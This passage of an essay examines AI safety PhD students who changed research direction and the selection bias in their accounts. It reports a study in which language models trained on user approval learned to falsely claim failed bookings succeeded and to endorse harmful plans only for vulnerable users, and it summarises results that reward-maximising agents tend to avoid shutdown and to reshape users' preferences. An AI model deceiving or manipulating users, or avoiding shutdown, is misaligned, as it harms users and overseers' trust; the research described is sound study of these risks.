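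He later developed a formal model of this problem. RL normally assumes that the reward function, the rule that scores each outcome, stays fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) let it depend on a person's current preferences, θ. An action a in situation s earns a reward R_θ(s, a) and may also change θ.

Suppose a reader rates serious news 6 out of 10 and gossip 2. After a month of nothing but gossip, she rates news 3 and gossip 9. By her original ratings, the switch to gossip left her four points a day worse off, but by her new ones it left her six points better off. A system trained only to maximise her ratings will tend to learn to change her tastes, because she will then give gossip a 9, more than the 6 she first gave news. Carroll and his co-authors show that alignment methods that assume fixed preferences can reward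 a system for this kind of influence without anyone intending it.

Around the start of his fifth year, Carroll presented experiments on language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on approval from simulated users. According to their post of the same title, in each round of training they simulated thousands of conversations, then used the one-sixteenth that the users rated highest as good examples and the one-sixteenth rated lowest as bad ones.

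In one setting, the model worked as a booking assistant whose booking tool always failed, and it learned to tell users their bookings had succeeded. In another, it played a therapist. Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded it for approving of harmful plans, it learned to approve of such plans with those users and behaved normally with the rest. The team then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant stopped falsely claiming success but began to talk users out of booking.

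These results come from simulated users. The vulnerable ones were given character descriptions, such as a tendency to depend on the therapist's advice, which gave the model an easy cue. The team found in early tests that the exact description didn't matter much, but real users may not reveal their weaknesses as clearly.

In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk from October 2024, Carroll says the team ran the experiments because they suspected that training on user feedback would increase manipulation, and because companies were already using such feedback. He doesn't describe the work as a change of direction, and his publications suggest that it was only partly one. He was still concerned with AI systems that influence people for a reward. But the therapy experiment is mostly about exploiting wishes that users already have, whereas the formal model is about changing those wishes.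 A chapter linking the two would need to explain this difference.

Money doesn't seem to have been an obstacle. An NSF fellowship supported Carroll, MATS funded two of his co-authors and some of the computing, and OpenAI and Anthropic provided free credits for their models. Nobody had to justify research on a chatbot therapist under a grant for recommender systems.

By December 2025, after his move to language models, Carroll was on OpenAI's safety team and on leave from his PhD, according to MATS's *Micah Carroll*.

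### Alex Turner: a change of supervisor and a later regret

Turner began his doctorate in Oregon in autumn 2016 and first worked on computational chemistry. In his second year he became convinced that AI safety mattered more. He and his supervisor disagreed about the need to prepare for more advanced systems, and he doubted that his supervisor would support a change of topic. Before deciding, he sought advice from friends, his university's confidential advisers and safety researchers elsewhere.

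The choice became urgent when Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Carroll later studied, offered Turner a summer internship. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, Turner (2022) recalls thinking he would rather get expelled than miss it. He found a new supervisor who would let him work on safety, and was prepared to lose his funding. He had about four years left, far more than most students who consider such a change.

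Turner then worked on impact measures, which are ways to stop an RL agent from causing side effects that its designers forgot to forbid. His version penalises an agent for changing its ability to do other tasks. In a simple form, the agent receives:

R(s, a) − λ |Q(s, a) − Q(s, nothing)|

R is the reward for the main task. Q measures how well the agent could still do another task, either after action a or after doing nothing, and λ scales the penalty. Suppose pushing a box into a corner earns 5 points but lowers Q from 10 to 4. With λ = 1, the agent receives 5 − 6 = −1, so it does better to leave the box alone.

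Turner's other main subject was power-seeking. For example, an agent might be able to shut down, which leads to one outcome, or keep running, which lets it reach any of three others. If we score the four outcomes at random, an agent that always pursues the best one will avoid shutting down in three cases out of four, because three of the outcomes require it to keep running. Turner proved much more general results of this kind, and his thesis stayed on the subject.

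As he finished his PhD, Turner was proud of this research but wrote that he should have stopped working on impact measures and power-seeking "way earlier than I did". In 2019 a fellow researcher had urged him to sketch the alignment problem from end to end. He felt unready and kept proving theorems, which was comfortable and clearly bounded work. In the spring of 2022, Quintin Pope approached him with a new theory of how people form their values. Turner gave it only about a 5% chance of leading fairly directly to a solution, but that was enough to make his older work look less promising. He also came to doubt any method that consists of a better reward function, because researchers don't know how a given reward shapes the goals a network learns.

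In the comments, another researcher agreed with Turner about impact measures but defended the work on power-seeking. Turner asked whether anyone could imagine saying later that alignment might have gone unsolved without it. The commenter found that plausible, because others could use the formal results to design systems that don't seek power. The commenter also often sent the paper to researchers at DeepMind, especially those in RL, who took a formal conference paper more seriously than earlier informal arguments.

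Very few theses would pass Turner's test. The commenter's second point is more persuasive because it describes a use the paper had already had. Still, a paper can be useful even if its author could have spent the last year of work better, so the reply doesn't show Turner was wrong to regret the timing.

He moved to language models after finishing his degree. In 2023 he and several collaborators altered the internal activity of a small network trained with RL to navigate mazes, and used a similar technique to steer GPT-2 XL's output. He later joined Google DeepMind. He had expressed his regret in mid-2022, before ChatGPT came out, because his opinion of the theory had changed, not because a new language model had made his thesis pointless.

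### Lawrence Chan and Erik Jenner: from theory to experiments

Chan started his PhD at Berkeley in autumn 2018 and, like Carroll, had Dragan and Russell as supervisors. He worked on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from what they do. If a man walks past two cafés to reach a third, he probably prefers the third, unless the others are closed. Chan hoped that a far more ambitious version could teach an AI system human values in general.

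In *How my views on AI(S) have changed over the last 5.5 years* (2024), Chan calls most of his work on this "basically useless". He attributes the change to several developments over the years. GPT-2 persuaded him in 2019 that training larger models on more data would keep improving them. He had hoped for mathematical guarantees from machine-learning theory, but they turned out to be too loose to be informative, while quick experiments and obvious methods worked better than he had expected.

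His jobs during the doctorate show how far his research moved. His MATS page lists research on interpretability and adversarial training at Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, and then evaluations of language models at the organisation now called METR, starting in January 2023, during his fifth year. His METR page describes him as a former PhD student, which could mean he finished the degree or left without it. Chan writes that he left METR for a time and rejoined in August 2024. His more recent LessWrong profile, under the name LawrenceC, lists his employer as Cal OES, California's emergency services agency.

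Chan dropped his research question and method, and seems to have left academia, which he is now confident is the wrong place for him. He had assumed that his strength was proving theorems, but thinks that most of his value in the two years before he wrote the post came from technical writing and helping to finish projects.

Jenner, whose shorter post inspired Chan's, changed direction sooner. In *How my views on AI have changed over the last 1.5 years*, he describes the first year and a half of an AI safety PhD that began with theory. He had thought he was badly suited to experiments, but concluded that he had disliked them only because they were an afterthought in projects designed around theory. He advises most students at his stage to spend more time doing reasonable research and less time looking for the best possible topic. Because he changed his methods before he had several chapters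 to connect, the change was much easier for him than for Chan.

### A more recent account

*What I'm Up To Now* (2025) is a short note by a doctoral student at University College London who had spent a year building robots at a start-up in Singapore. His earlier interests included interpretability and open-ended learning, in which a system keeps acquiring new skills without a final goal. He now studies how language models generalise from their training data.

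By December 2025 he had spent almost six months at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, and had published a paper there on inoculation prompting. This technique adds an instruction to the training data that asks for an unwanted behaviour, so that the model learns to produce it only on request. For example, if all the training answers are in Spanish and in capital letters, adding a line that asks for Spanish can help the model learn to use capitals without answering in Spanish all the time.

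He praises the small, focused team and writes that he has become much happier. He doesn't describe robotics as a mistake or explain in detail why he left it. He also wrote the note partway through a project that was going well, and he might judge the change differently when he has to write the thesis.

### Students who stayed with RL

Some students kept working on RL and did well. Adam Gleave was a doctoral student at Berkeley from 2017 to 2023, and CHAI's *Our People* describes his research as mainly about specifying rewards. He developed a measure of the difference between two reward functions, and showed that an opponent who seems to move at random can make a trained game-playing agent fail. He also founded FAR AI, the safety organisation that published Carroll's talk. Working on RL clearly didn't prevent him from leading an organisation, though that is a different achievement from producing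 influential papers.

Khanh Nguyen worked on training text-generation systems with RL from human ratings, which later became a popular way to fine-tune large language models. A student who had left this line of research because it was unfashionable would have missed the years when it was most useful. Nguyen went on to research posts at Princeton and CHAI.

*Influence-Aware Safety for Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), a doctoral thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, is a good comparison with Carroll. Like Carroll's work, it starts from the influence of recommender systems on people, but it extends this concern to robots that must share a space with people without hurting them. Its author finished the thesis while Carroll was on leave, without switching to language models. The two students may have wanted different things, so this doesn't show that staying was the better choice.

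### What the cases share, and who is missing

Yong, Carroll, Turner, Chan and the London student all worked with an organisation outside their research group around the time they changed direction. This gave them colleagues who already knew the new area and, in Carroll's case, money for collaborators. This help may explain some of their success, but organisations like these choose people who already look promising.

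None of the five describes a supervisor who blocked the change. Turner came closest to being blocked, but he found another supervisor. Students who can't find a supervisor are harder to trace. Interconnects' *My path into AI* describes a student who arrived at Berkeley in 2017 with a background in physics and tiny mechanical devices. He asked to join the groups of two leading RL professors, who both politely refused, and he had no real leads for some time afterwards. We know about those refusals because he eventually got into AI and wrote about it.

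This kind of selection can make changes of direction look more successful than they are. Suppose 100 students change direction and 50 are glad they did. If one in five of the glad students publishes an account, but only one in 25 of the others does, there will be 10 positive accounts and two negative ones. That makes 83% of the accounts positive, although only half the students were glad they changed. The students in Quanta's oral history are a similarly selected group.

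The published regrets don't correct for this. Turner and Chan criticise their old research severely, but each already had a good research job or went on to one. Someone who changed direction, ran out of funding and left without a degree could tell a student much more about the risks, but has less reason to write a public post.

The writers also aren't independent of one another. Turner, Carroll, Chan and Gleave all spent time at CHAI. One commenter told Chan that his changes of opinion were almost a summary of those of the average person working on catastrophic risk in the San Francisco Bay Area. Another told Jenner that most of his changes could be predicted from a wish to fit in with a friendly group. Jenner thought he had good reasons for his new views, but accepted that being around certain people and wanting to fit in with them had probably influenced him too. When several people from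 the same circle agree that theory was a waste of time, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached that view independently.

Advice based on hindsight can also mislead someone at an earlier stage. Turner says it was a mistake to defer to established researchers and to try to catch up with their knowledge. A commenter replied that these are normal ways to learn at the start of a PhD, when a confused student is usually the one who has misunderstood. Turner could safely trust his own judgement more in 2022 partly because of what he had learned since 2018.

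A student can find a less selective sample in their own department. The graduate administrator or a long-serving professor may remember the last five or ten students who changed topic, including those who never finished, and some of those former students would probably answer an email.
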